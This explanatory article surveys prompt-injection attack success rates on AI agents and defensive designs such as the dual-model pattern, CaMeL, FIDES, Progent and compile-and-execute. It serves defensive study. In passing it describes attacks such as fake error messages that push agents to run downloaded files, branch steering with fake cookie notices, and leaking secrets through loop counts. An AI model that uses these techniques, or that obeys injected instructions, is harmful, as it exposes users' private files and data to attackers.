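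Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting injection while coding, operating a computer and browsing. The model let no attacks through in 129 browser scenarios. These scenarios probably involved adaptive attacks, because Anthropic lists its browser tests under adaptive attackers in the contents of a system card, the safety document it publishes with a model.

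According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, direct attacks on the Sol version of GPT-5.6 succeeded about 0.05% of the time in OpenAI's tests. These attacks count as adaptive because they came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find attacks. Indirect attacks, which were hidden in material that agents processed, succeeded 2.94–3.77% of the time, depending on the version. It is less clear how far those attacks adapted to the model.

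| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use, 129 scenarios | 0% | Probably adaptive |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts | Repeated attempts |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Adaptive |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injection | 0.05% | Adaptive |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection | 3.77% | OpenAI's own tests |
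| Gemini 3 Pro | AgentDojo | 2.3% | Fixed |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tests differ in tasks, attackers and number of attempts. The last row's result comes from Chen and colleagues, not from Google. A comparable public figure for Gemini 4 is hard to find, and outside measurements of Gemini 3 Pro are a weak guide to it, though they do suggest progress. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the competition's successful attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

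Developers' summaries for some later models compare resistance to injection without giving numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but also that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. All these results predate the November models in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

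Low attack success rates on agent tasks may not carry over to the reading jobs that orchestrators give to workers. In Chen and colleagues' tests, fixed attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on AgentDojo but 52.6% on SEP, a benchmark of ordinary text tasks. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 2.3% and 74.6%. The planted requests in SEP are mostly harmless, so models may be less likely to refuse them. But a browser agent that adds a planted sentence to its summary passes that sentence on to the orchestrator.

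### What a 0.5% chance means over 200 attempts

If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With *p* = 0.005 and *n* = 200, this is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in the competition, 8.5% per attempt, an attacker would have a 90% chance of succeeding within 26 attempts.

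Real attempts aren't independent, and the 0.5% is an average over easy and hard cases, so the formula's 63% can be too high or too low. Suppose a model always fails in one scenario out of 200 and never fails in the others. An attacker who picks one scenario at random and tries it 200 times has only a 0.5% chance of success, while one who tries each scenario once is certain to succeed.

The competition's results showed some of this unevenness. When the researchers reran attacks that had already beaten a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again on the same model. An attacker who has found a text that works therefore has a far better than 0.5% chance of success on the next try.

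Attackers in the competition could also learn from failed attempts by reading the agent's response and revising their text before trying again. For several models, successes came faster after someone had apparently found an approach that others could reuse. Over the whole competition, though, successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, so attackers kept finding attacks that worked but did not become much more efficient.

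Failures can also cluster. If 200 people send the same model to the same hostile page, it may resist nearly every time or fail for many of them, and you can't tell which from the average failure rate.

An agent that opens 200 pages is also unlikely to face anywhere near 200 attacks. Khodayari and colleagues found an injection on about one page in 124,000, so 200 pages picked at random from their sample would have a 0.16% chance of including one. But an attacker who knows which sites an agent visits could target those sites, making the agent more likely to encounter an injection.

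### Is the remaining risk manageable?

People who think so can point to how quickly models are improving. In Gray Swan's test, the success rate after 15 attempts fell by more than half between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Hostile pages also appear to be rare, and developers can add filters that the competition excluded. On this view, prompt injection could become like payment fraud, which companies keep at a tolerable level without eliminating it. An agent that saves its users a lot of work may be worth using even if it occasionally makes a serious mistake.

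The opposing view is that a security boundary has to hold against whatever input an attacker chooses, which an average success rate doesn't establish. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that limit what agents can do and keep untrusted text away from control flow. The Decoder notes that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions, in its discussion of alignment tests, that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and the same caution applies to injection tests.

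The comparison with payment fraud works best when someone can detect the damage and reverse it, as a bank does when it refunds a payment. Nobody can take back a stolen password or confidential file. Damage is also harder to detect when an attack makes the agent conceal what it did, as the competition usually required.

The falling rates are a good reason to let an agent summarize public pages, where a failure usually means a bad summary. They are a much weaker reason to give a web-reading team an executor with access to private files, because a single successful injection could let an attacker copy or delete those files.

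## Isolating the model that reads web pages

Trained models and filters still miss some injections, so input isolation treats any model that reads a page as one that may follow instructions in it. That model runs in a separate context without tools and returns only a restricted result to the agent that can act.

### The dual-model pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it gets only trusted input. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes material between the models.

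The controller keeps untrusted content in named variables. The privileged model can tell it where to send a variable, but never receives the text inside. Willison's example is an assistant that summarizes an email. For one museum in the opening-hours task, the steps would be:

1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the visitor page and store it as PAGE1.
2. The controller fetches the page and reports only that PAGE1 now exists.
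3. The privileged model requests the opening hours from PAGE1.
4. The controller sends this request to the quarantined model, with the page's text in place of the name.
5. The quarantined model answers, and the controller stores the answer as HOURS1.
6. The privileged model tells the controller to put HOURS1 in the spreadsheet.

An injection on the page could make the quarantined model fill HOURS1 with nonsense. It couldn't make that model run a command, and its text would never reach the model that can run commands. This protection doesn't depend on either model detecting an attack.

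The last step can still go wrong if the controller pastes HOURS1 into the text of a program, as Magentic-One's Coder does with the hours. A page could then supply code instead of hours, much like a visitor typing SQL into a username box. It is safer for the program to read the hours from a separate data file.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes software more complicated and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection. The controller also eventually shows the quarantined model's answer to the user, and that answer could persuade them to copy private data into a website. It could also contain a link or image whose address sends private data to an attacker, so Willison would allow only approved addresses. In 2025, he welcomed CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that fixes a flaw in the pattern by checking where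 each piece of data goes.

More restrictively, the privileged model can't respond to anything on the page, such as a notice that the hours are in a PDF. Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is exactly one of them and pass it to the privileged model. Later designers have mostly tried to widen this exception without letting instructions through.

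### Processing documents separately and deleting old text

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, set out the general principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, its designers must make it impossible for that input to trigger any action that could do harm. The agent's output also must not pose a risk elsewhere, for example by including a link that leaks data.

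"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" recommends building agents for particular jobs, on the grounds that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they run on the current kind of language model. The paper describes six patterns and discusses how they would apply to ten applications, but it doesn't measure attack success rates. Three of the patterns, including the dual-model pattern, concern how an agent handles untrusted text. The others mostly fix the agent's actions in advance.

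The map-reduce pattern gives each document to its own isolated model. In one example, an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and returns only yes or no, and the agent collects the files marked yes. Text in a hostile file can cause that file to be wrongly marked as an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent treats any other file. In the museum task, a separate model would read each museum's page, so text on the first museum's page couldn't change the hours recorded for the second.

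The step that combines the answers also needs protection. Ordinary code can combine them using a method that still works when one answer is bad. If a model combines them, software has to check that each answer is harmless, for example that it is a number.

Context minimisation removes text from the context once the agent has used it. Suppose a customer requests a quote for a car and adds instructions to offer a huge discount. The system turns the message into a database query, then deletes the message before a model writes the reply. This protects against hostile text in the user's own message, including text the user unknowingly copied from a website. It doesn't protect the step before the deletion, so in a medical example, a patient's message can still distort the summary of symptoms that replaces it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest limiting that summary to fixed fields, which leaves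 no room for an instruction.

### How much an answer can carry

*Fixed fields* can mean anything from a single yes or no to a long list. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information, so it is possible to compare what different answers in the museum task could carry:

| What the reader returns | Most it can carry | Room for a written instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the museum opens on Mondays | 1 bit | None |
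| One of four outcomes: hours found, hours in a PDF, site moved, page did not load | 2 bits | None |
| A week's opening and closing times, in half-hour steps | About 71 bits | None |
| A text field of up to 200 characters | About 1,300 bits | A short one |
| A free-text summary | No fixed limit | As much as the summary's length allows |

In the third row, each day has 1,177 possible values: closed, or one of 1,176 pairs of times. The fourth row assumes 95 possible characters. In theory, 71 bits could encode about eleven characters of text, but the orchestrator would receive them as times and would have nothing to convert them back into words.

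*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that ranks types of answer in this way. The privileged model specifies the type of answer, and software enforces it through constrained decoding, which prevents the quarantined model from producing any token that doesn't fit. A developer can then let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted page influence an important action, but prevent free text from the same page from influencing it.

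In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues tested agents that could pass on only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a preset list. They also limited the length of lists, in case an attacker tried to spell out a message in numbers.

The shopping agent turned each customer review into two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supported the product and how relevant it was. The calendar agent turned emails into a list of preset time slots. The bug-fixing agent turned a bug report into file numbers, line numbers and categories. The model that read the report had a command line, but the privileged agent made the repair on a clean copy of the code.

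| Agent | Model | Utility without defence | Utility with defence | Attack success without defence | Attack success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because no wording from the attacker can reach the privileged agent. The tests used one fixed attack text per agent, which would be weak evidence for a filter, but here they mainly confirm that the software works as intended.

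The bug-fixing agent performed worse because much of the useful information in a bug report is in its prose. That agent's format also took considerable testing to get right. Opening hours are much more like meeting times, because a developer knows in advance which facts the agent needs and can fit them into a few fields.

### A valid answer can still be false

Suppose a museum closes at 18:00 and the reader returns 20:00. The software accepts the answer because 20:00 is a valid time, and the spreadsheet is wrong. Code can reject a closing time that comes before the opening time, but it can't tell which of two plausible times is true. Jacob and colleagues say their method doesn't prevent misinformation, which they treat as a separate problem from prompt injection.

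Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that some attackers gain little by tricking the reader model. Someone who tricks it into marking a file as an invoice could have supplied a real invoice instead, and a reviewer who tricks it into giving a product top marks could have written a glowing review. This argument works when the attacker is entitled to supply the information, but it works less well for a web page with several authors. A visitor who hides an instruction in a review on a museum's page might change the opening hours that the reader returns, although visitors don't set those hours.

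The same problem arises in their example of an assistant that screens job applications. The privileged model writes a template for comparing candidates, and quarantined models fill in details such as years of experience. An injection in a CV can't rewrite the template, but it can inflate the reported years of experience. The researchers suggest showing the user which part of the CV supports each value.

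Combining several sources can limit the damage. Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent uses the median of the review scores, so one dishonest review among many has little effect, though an attacker could post many dishonest reviews. A museum usually has only one official page. A second model reading that page would be exposed to the same injection, so a useful check would need a separate source, such as a tourist office.

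False values can also change what the agents do next. If the reader wrongly reports that the hours are in a PDF, the orchestrator may call FileSurfer. The attacker can pick any outcome on the developer's list but can't add one. A restricted format would therefore do little good if any of those outcomes were dangerous, such as one that led the system to run a downloaded file.

### How AgentSys keeps pages out of the main agent's memory

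Wen and colleagues measured how injected text can keep working while it stays in an agent's context. They designed AgentSys to keep that text out. Before each tool call, the main agent specifies the fields to return, such as a name and an email address, and their types. A short-lived worker receives the tool's raw output, the list of fields, and a compact record of earlier calls, but not the user's request or the main agent's conversation.

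The worker extracts the fields and returns them in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Only this result enters the main agent's context. The main agent chooses the fields before the page arrives, so the page can't openly add a field to the request.

The software checks only that the worker's returned result is readable JSON, and relies on the worker's model to follow the list of fields. Fields can also contain free text, so a "name" field could carry an injected instruction. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can still exploit text fields.

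AgentSys workers can call tools, unlike Willison's quarantined model. If a worker tries to do something with outside effects, such as sending an email, another model, the validator, compares the call with the user's request. The validator doesn't receive raw tool output, but it receives the call's arguments, which a hijacked worker could have written. If the validator rejects the call, a sanitizer deletes anything resembling an instruction from the page and the worker tries again, up to a set limit.

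On AgentDojo, with a fixed attack, the results were:

| Model | Attack success without AgentSys | With AgentSys | Utility without AgentSys | With AgentSys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30.7% | 0.8% | 63.5% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4o | 51.7% | 2.5% | 70.9% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9% | 4.1% | 74.5% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.8% | 1.2% | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.8% | 0.3% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
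| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.1% | 3.5% | 38.2% | 26.4% |

Wen and colleagues say that AgentSys slightly improves utility. This is true of GPT-4o mini, the model in their main tests. Utility also improved for GPT-4o but fell for the other four models. GPT-5.1 already resisted most of these attacks, and AgentSys stopped most of the few that still succeeded but lowered the model's utility by about ten points. Developers using newer models may face a similar trade-off, though the paper didn't test any later ones.

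Isolation stopped more attacks than the validator and sanitizer did. On GPT-4o mini, 2.2% of attacks succeeded with isolation alone, compared with 8.6% with the validator and sanitizer but no isolation. But isolation alone reduced utility to 56.1%. The full system used about four times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

The researchers also tried adaptive attacks that targeted the returned fields, again only on GPT-4o mini. An automated search for better attack texts raised the success rate to 2.1% overall and 6.9% in the Banking suite. These rates are low for adaptive attacks, but they show that text fields don't give the same guarantee as numbers and preset choices.

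### Short hints for tasks that don't fit a form

Some jobs need more explanation than a few fields can hold. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) lets the reading agent send short free-text hints to an agent that can act. The reading agent has a record of what the acting agent has done so far, so a hint needs to supply only what is missing for the next step. Software blocks or shortens hints over a limit, usually 100 characters, and a detector checks each hint for injections.

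In a test of this defence with GPT-5.2 on 232 bug-fixing tasks, the acting agent fixed no bugs when the reader couldn't send anything back. With hints, it fixed 62.5% of them, about the same as the 61.2% for an undefended agent. A static attack succeeded 97.0% of the time without the defence and never with it.

For an adaptive attack, the researchers wrote hostile hints and planted instructions directing the reader to copy them. In a separate test, the reader copied the hints every time. In full runs, the acting agent carried out the attacker's goal in 11 of the 232 tasks, or 4.7%. When the researchers repeated those 11 tasks five times each, the attack never worked again, so success seems to have depended partly on chance.

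Jacob and colleagues' fixed types kept out all of the attacker's wording but lowered their bug-fixing agent's utility by 23 percentage points. Twin Agent's free-text hints did not measurably reduce utility on a similar set of bugs, but the design relies on the acting agent and the detector to resist a short injection. In a small test with different limits, longer hints increased both utility and attack success. Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee.

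Hints worked less well for web content. In AgentDojo's Slack suite, where the agent reads web pages, Twin Agent reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 92.4% to zero, but utility fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

### Why an ordinary browser agent isn't isolated

Magentic-One's WebSurfer has a separate context from the orchestrator's, but this does not isolate it, because its free-text replies can still carry an attack to the other agents. In Triedman and colleagues' experiments, those replies carried attacks in the form of false errors.

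Having WebSurfer summarize the page wouldn't prevent this. Willison warned in 2023 that when one model's output becomes another's input, an injection can pass between them, either intact or modified. WebSurfer can also click and type, so if hijacked, it could submit a form without the orchestrator's involvement.

To isolate the model that reads web pages, a developer could have it return only the week's times and one of the four outcomes in the earlier table, instead of a report. The system would still have to navigate the museum's site by reading links and choosing among them. The same model could do this in a browser with no logged-in accounts, but it would then have more power than a strictly quarantined model.

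The reader should also receive very little private information, because a reader with a browser can leak data by putting it in a web address. Jacob and colleagues let the privileged agent send anything to the reader because the reader can't choose the system's actions, but that restriction doesn't prevent this leak. For the museum task, the reader needs only the museum's name and the form to fill in.

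Developers no longer have to build all of this themselves. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES for Agent Framework, AutoGen's successor. By default, FIDES replaces untrusted tool results with variable names and sends the text to a quarantined model without tools. That model's answers still count as untrusted. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* adds that constrained decoding can extract information from such text while giving attackers little ability to manipulate the agent's actions.

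The protection depends on developers labelling their data sources, because the software treats results from an unlabelled tool as trusted. If a developer connects a browser agent as a tool and forgets the label, the agent's reports will go straight to the main model.

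## Separating the plan from what the pages say

Isolation keeps a page's text away from the model that can act, but that model still has to choose what to do. Magentic-One's orchestrator chooses the next step after every report, so a page that affects a report can affect that choice. Under privilege separation, the privileged model uses only trusted input to decide what the system may do, before any model reads a page.

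Peters-Gill and colleagues define this goal precisely. In their terms, a control-flow plan is a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools the system calls and in what order for any values the tools might return. A system has control-flow integrity if it always stays within such a plan and the plan depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. A page can then affect which of the plan's paths the system takes, but it can't add a new one.

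### From a fixed menu to a program

In the strictest design, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the action-selector pattern, the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions. Their example is a customer service chatbot that can retrieve a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the settings for passwords or payment details. The model matches the customer's message to one of these actions and never receives the result, so a hostile order page cannot influence it. For the museum task, such a system could open the three websites, but the user would have to read them and make the spreadsheet.

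In the plan-then-execute pattern, results return to the model but can't change its list of actions. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Before it reads any calendar entry, the model plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss's address. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the address, but it can rewrite the body of the email. Magentic-One's orchestrator also plans first, but it lacks this protection because its agents can depart from the plan.

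If a museum might publish its hours either on a web page or in a PDF, a simple list of calls can't easily handle both cases. The code-then-execute pattern replaces the list with a program, which can contain conditions and loops and can call a quarantined model to read untrusted text. The privileged model can write a branch for each case without knowing which one applies. This also gives a page more influence, because the quarantined model's answer determines which branch runs.

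### How CaMeL runs a program

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced CaMeL, the best-known example of this pattern. CaMeL fixes a flaw in the dual-model pattern, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an injection in the notes could make it return the attacker's address. The assistant would then send the document to the attacker without departing from its plan.

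In CaMeL, the privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python. CaMeL uses Python because language models already write it well. A custom interpreter then runs the program one element at a time. To extract information from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model and requires an answer of a stated type, such as an email address.

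The interpreter also labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and the label carries over to anything the program derives from that value. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they describe data and don't themselves grant access.

Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a security policy, which is ordinary code that checks the labels on the call's arguments. A policy for email might allow a message to a trusted address and require the user's confirmation for any other. In Bob's case, the address is labeled as coming from the meeting notes, so the interpreter can stop the email even though sending one was part of the plan.

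The museum task could look like this in CaMeL's style. The example is invented, and `ask_reader` stands for a call to the quarantined model:

```python
museums = {"First": SITE_1, "Second": SITE_2, "Third": SITE_3}
rows = []

for name, site in museums.items():
    source = open_page(site)
    place = ask_reader("Where are the opening hours?", source,
                       answer=["page", "pdf", "missing"])
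    if place == "pdf":
        link = ask_reader("Find the link to the PDF", source,
                          answer=Link)
        source = open_file(link)
    if place == "missing":
        hours = None
    else:
        hours = ask_reader("Read this week's hours", source,
                           answer=WeekHours)
    rows.append([name, hours])

save_spreadsheet("opening_hours.xlsx", rows)
```

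The user has supplied the three addresses. A developer could set these policies for the program's values:

| Value | Sources on its label | Use in the program | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| `site` | The user | Opens a page | Allow |
| `place` | That museum's site | Selects a branch | None, because no tool receives it |
| `link` | That museum's site | Opens a file | Allow only if the file is on the site the user named |
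| `rows` | The user and all three sites | Fills the spreadsheet | Allow, because the file stays in the user's folder |

Suppose the third site serves a fake error message whose supposed fix is to run a file, as in Triedman and colleagues' attack. The privileged model never receives the message, and no line of the program runs a downloaded file. The program also doesn't need a command line, because a dedicated tool writes the spreadsheet. The attacker can still make the reader return "missing", a bad link or false hours. The policy would block a link to another site, but not the false hours.

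CaMeL can also improve privacy. Reading a page is easier than planning a task, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's computer. The company that provides the privileged model then receives the request but not the pages or files.

The main drawback is that someone has to write and maintain the policies. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that users can tire of approving actions. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) report that CaMeL completes 67% of AgentDojo tasks. They attribute many of the failures to a policy that treats all untrusted input as equally risky, and suggest lighter checks for actions that only read public data.

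Labels also miss some indirect leaks. Tallam and Miller describe a program that fetches a web page a number of times equal to a secret value. The program never sends the secret, but the website's owner can learn it by counting the visits. They suggest limiting such loops or blocking consequential actions inside them. Errors that occur only for certain secret values can also reveal information, as can the time a step takes.

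CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, and a team of agents that call one another needs an extended version, multi-CaMeL.

### Microsoft's FIDES plans one step at a time

FIDES, the system in Microsoft's *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also tracks the sources of data, but its privileged model chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole plan in advance. After each action, the model receives the result with variable names in place of untrusted text. For example, it might receive the dates and amounts in a list of bank transactions but not the descriptions, which an outsider could have written.

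Each label has two parts. The integrity part marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both kinds counts as untrusted. The confidentiality part lists who may read the data. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan another, then only Bob and Carol may read a text that combines them:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

FIDES checks tool calls against two basic rules. A consequential action needs a trusted context and trusted arguments. Information may go to recipients *R* only if they are all among its permitted readers *S* (*R ⊆ S*). Developers can relax the first rule for particular arguments, for instance by requiring the recipient of a message to come from a trusted source but allowing text from the web in the body.

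The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a fixed attack. An ordinary agent without checks let 152 injections succeed. FIDES without its policy checks let 21 succeed, because its model could still choose to read hidden text and then act on it. With the checks on, none succeeded. The same checks also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, but at a heavy cost in utility, shown here for runs without an attack:

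| Suite | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four suites, utility was 84% without checks, 42% for the ordinary agent with checks, and 50% for FIDES. Hiding untrusted text therefore recovered only a small part of the lost utility. FIDES did better with a stronger planner, completing 68% of Travel tasks when it ran on OpenAI's o1 reasoning model.

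Many Banking failures were intended. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill according to instructions in a file, reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment. In another task, the user asked the agent to change the password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a transaction suspicious from its amount, without reading its description, so the context stayed trusted and the policy allowed the change.

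The way the researchers assigned labels is part of the reason no attacks succeeded. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it. A developer protecting a real system has no list of the fields attackers will use and could miss one.

### Progent limits the calls but not the reading

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent's design unchanged and places a check between the agent and its tools. The agent still reads pages, and an attacker can still influence it. Rules specify which tools the agent may call and with which arguments, and software blocks any call that no rule allows.

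In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has sent by email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. One task on the list is to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the policy has to expand to allow reading emails and posting to Slack. Once the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow posts only to that name. One of the emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox. Even if the agent obeys, the call fails because no rule allows it to send email.

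A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An injection could influence these proposals, so a solver, a program that tests logical statements, compares each new policy with the old one. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Anything that would allow a new call needs approval from a person or from a rule set in advance.

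With GPT-4o, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated tasks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility changed little on either benchmark. These tests assumed a careless user who approved every expansion of the policy. With careful human review, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. When the initial policy was left unchanged, 2.5% succeeded, so most of the protection came from rules written before the agent read anything untrusted. Shi and colleagues also tried Progent on an AutoGen team with a coordinator and six workers, where it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

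*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes when they write such policies by hand, and that hostile text in a tool's result could cause an update that loosens them. Progent's solver would detect the loosening, but that helps only if someone then rejects the update. Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as one that persuades a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product.

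| | CaMeL | FIDES | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model chooses actions | Before reading any untrusted text | One at a time, with untrusted text hidden by default | One at a time, with untrusted text visible |
| What software checks at a tool call | Where the arguments came from and who may read them | The labels on the context and the arguments | The tool's name and the arguments' values |
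| What people have to supply | Policies for each tool | Labels for data sources and policies for tools | Decisions on expansions, and any permanent rules |

Progent had the smallest effect on utility in these tests, and it is the easiest of the three to add to an existing agent. But it lacks CaMeL's guarantee that untrusted text can't influence the choice of actions. The tests also used only fixed attacks, so the results are weaker evidence for Progent, whose agent still reads the hostile text.

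### Why a browser is harder to plan for

These systems work best with tools such as `send_email`, whose name indicates what it does, but browser agents often click a point on the screen instead. Depending on the page, the same click could show opening hours, buy a ticket or delete an account. A planner that hasn't received the page can't choose where to click, and a policy can't separate safe clicks from unsafe ones by their coordinates. Shi and colleagues leave such clicks outside Progent's scope.

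#### Replacing clicks with named operations

*Position* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving agents a set of documented functions for each website, such as one that searches for products and one that retrieves reviews. In its compile-and-execute design, a model writes a program from the user's request and the functions' documentation. The model can test drafts against made-up responses, but it has to finalize the program before anything reads the live site. While the program runs, quarantined models can extract or classify text but can't change the program.

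Trusted functions alone don't protect the agent. An ordinary agent could retrieve reviews through one trusted function, then follow an instruction in a review by calling another to put a product in the user's cart. Setting the program before the agent reads any reviews prevents this, unless the task already included adding a product to the cart.

To see how many tasks would fit this design, six annotators examined 860 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark with simulated shops, forums and other sites. They judged that 81% needed only a fixed program and 19% also needed a quarantined model, for example to find negative reviews. None required a new plan during the task.

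The annotators didn't run an agent. They also assumed that every site offered a complete and trustworthy set of functions, which is far from true today. Existing functions covered only 33% of the 129 tasks on the benchmark's forum. The study is therefore evidence that many web tasks don't inherently require replanning, but it doesn't show that compile-and-execute agents can complete them now.

Developers could build missing functions by automating a browser, but a site redesign could break those functions. If a model builds the functions by exploring live pages, an injection in a review could also make it write a harmful function that every later program would trust. Piet and colleagues therefore want someone to write or validate the functions before agents use them.

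Compile-and-execute might save tokens while a task runs, especially if users rerun the same program, but the researchers haven't measured this. Developers would have to weigh any savings against the work of writing each program and maintaining the functions for each site.

#### Planning for screens the model can't see

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that click and type. The privileged model writes a single program with branches for situations that might arise, such as a cookie notice, a login page or a click that has no effect.

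Before each action, a quarantined vision model describes the screen. A second call to a quarantined model compares the description with the expected state written in the program, and the interpreter uses the result to choose a branch. To click a button, the program gets the button's coordinates from the vision model. The privileged model never receives the screenshot or any of these outputs.

Such programs averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. About half the steps were alternatives that didn't run.

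The researchers tested the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop software and web browsers. Without the defence, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 109 of the tasks that OSWorld can score automatically. With the defence, the system solved 28% of those tasks on the first attempt and 57% at least once in five attempts. Foerster and colleagues emphasise the higher figure, but achieving it in practice would require someone to pick out the successful attempt.

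They also report that the design improved the performance of a small open model, UI-TARS, by 19%, but this compares the best of three attempts with what appears to be one attempt by the undefended agent. On a first attempt, the defended system solved 51 of 339 tasks, while UI-TARS without the defense solved 60. That is a modest loss for such a strict design, although the defended system also had help from a separate model that wrote its plans.

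The defended system used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES solved a similar share of tasks but used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the planner the full history at every step. For computer use, writing the whole plan at once therefore took far fewer tokens, even though many of the planned steps never ran.

### What a fixed plan still permits

Piet and colleagues distinguish control-flow hijacking from outcome manipulation, in which an attacker changes the result of the user's task without replacing the task. Foerster and colleagues use "branch steering" for attacks that lead a program down one of its existing paths. In the museum program, the three could look like this:

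| Attack | Example | Does the fixed program stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Control-flow hijacking | The site causes the system to run a downloaded file | Yes, because the program has no such step |
| Outcome manipulation | The reader returns 20:00 as the closing time when it is 18:00 | No |
| Branch steering | The reader wrongly reports that the hours are in a PDF, and the program opens a file | No, though a policy can restrict which file |

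Branch steering also changes which tools run, but only among calls already in the plan. Piet and colleagues' definition of outcome manipulation also covers it, since they compare such attacks to changing a program's data.

Ordinary code can prevent some manipulation. Piet and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200. An injected review might lead a reactive agent to ignore the limit and buy a $2,000 pair. A program that checks prices against the limit would reject that pair whatever the review contained. But code can't determine which headphones are best, so a false review could still affect which pair under $200 the agent chooses.

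Foerster and colleagues demonstrated branch steering with a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Programs for browsing often start by closing such notices, so an attacker can predict this step. The vision model mistook the advertisement for a real notice, and the click took the agent to a site the attacker had chosen.

They then tried two extra checks. The first compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and it caught the fake in one kind of advertisement but not in another. In the second, an independent model reviewed the vision model's answer, but it had trouble catching fake notices without also rejecting legitimate pages. Another attack, which made small changes to an image's pixels, fooled the vision model and passed the checks even when the researchers set them to favour security over utility. Adding the second model raised token use to 6.57 times that of the undefended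 agent.

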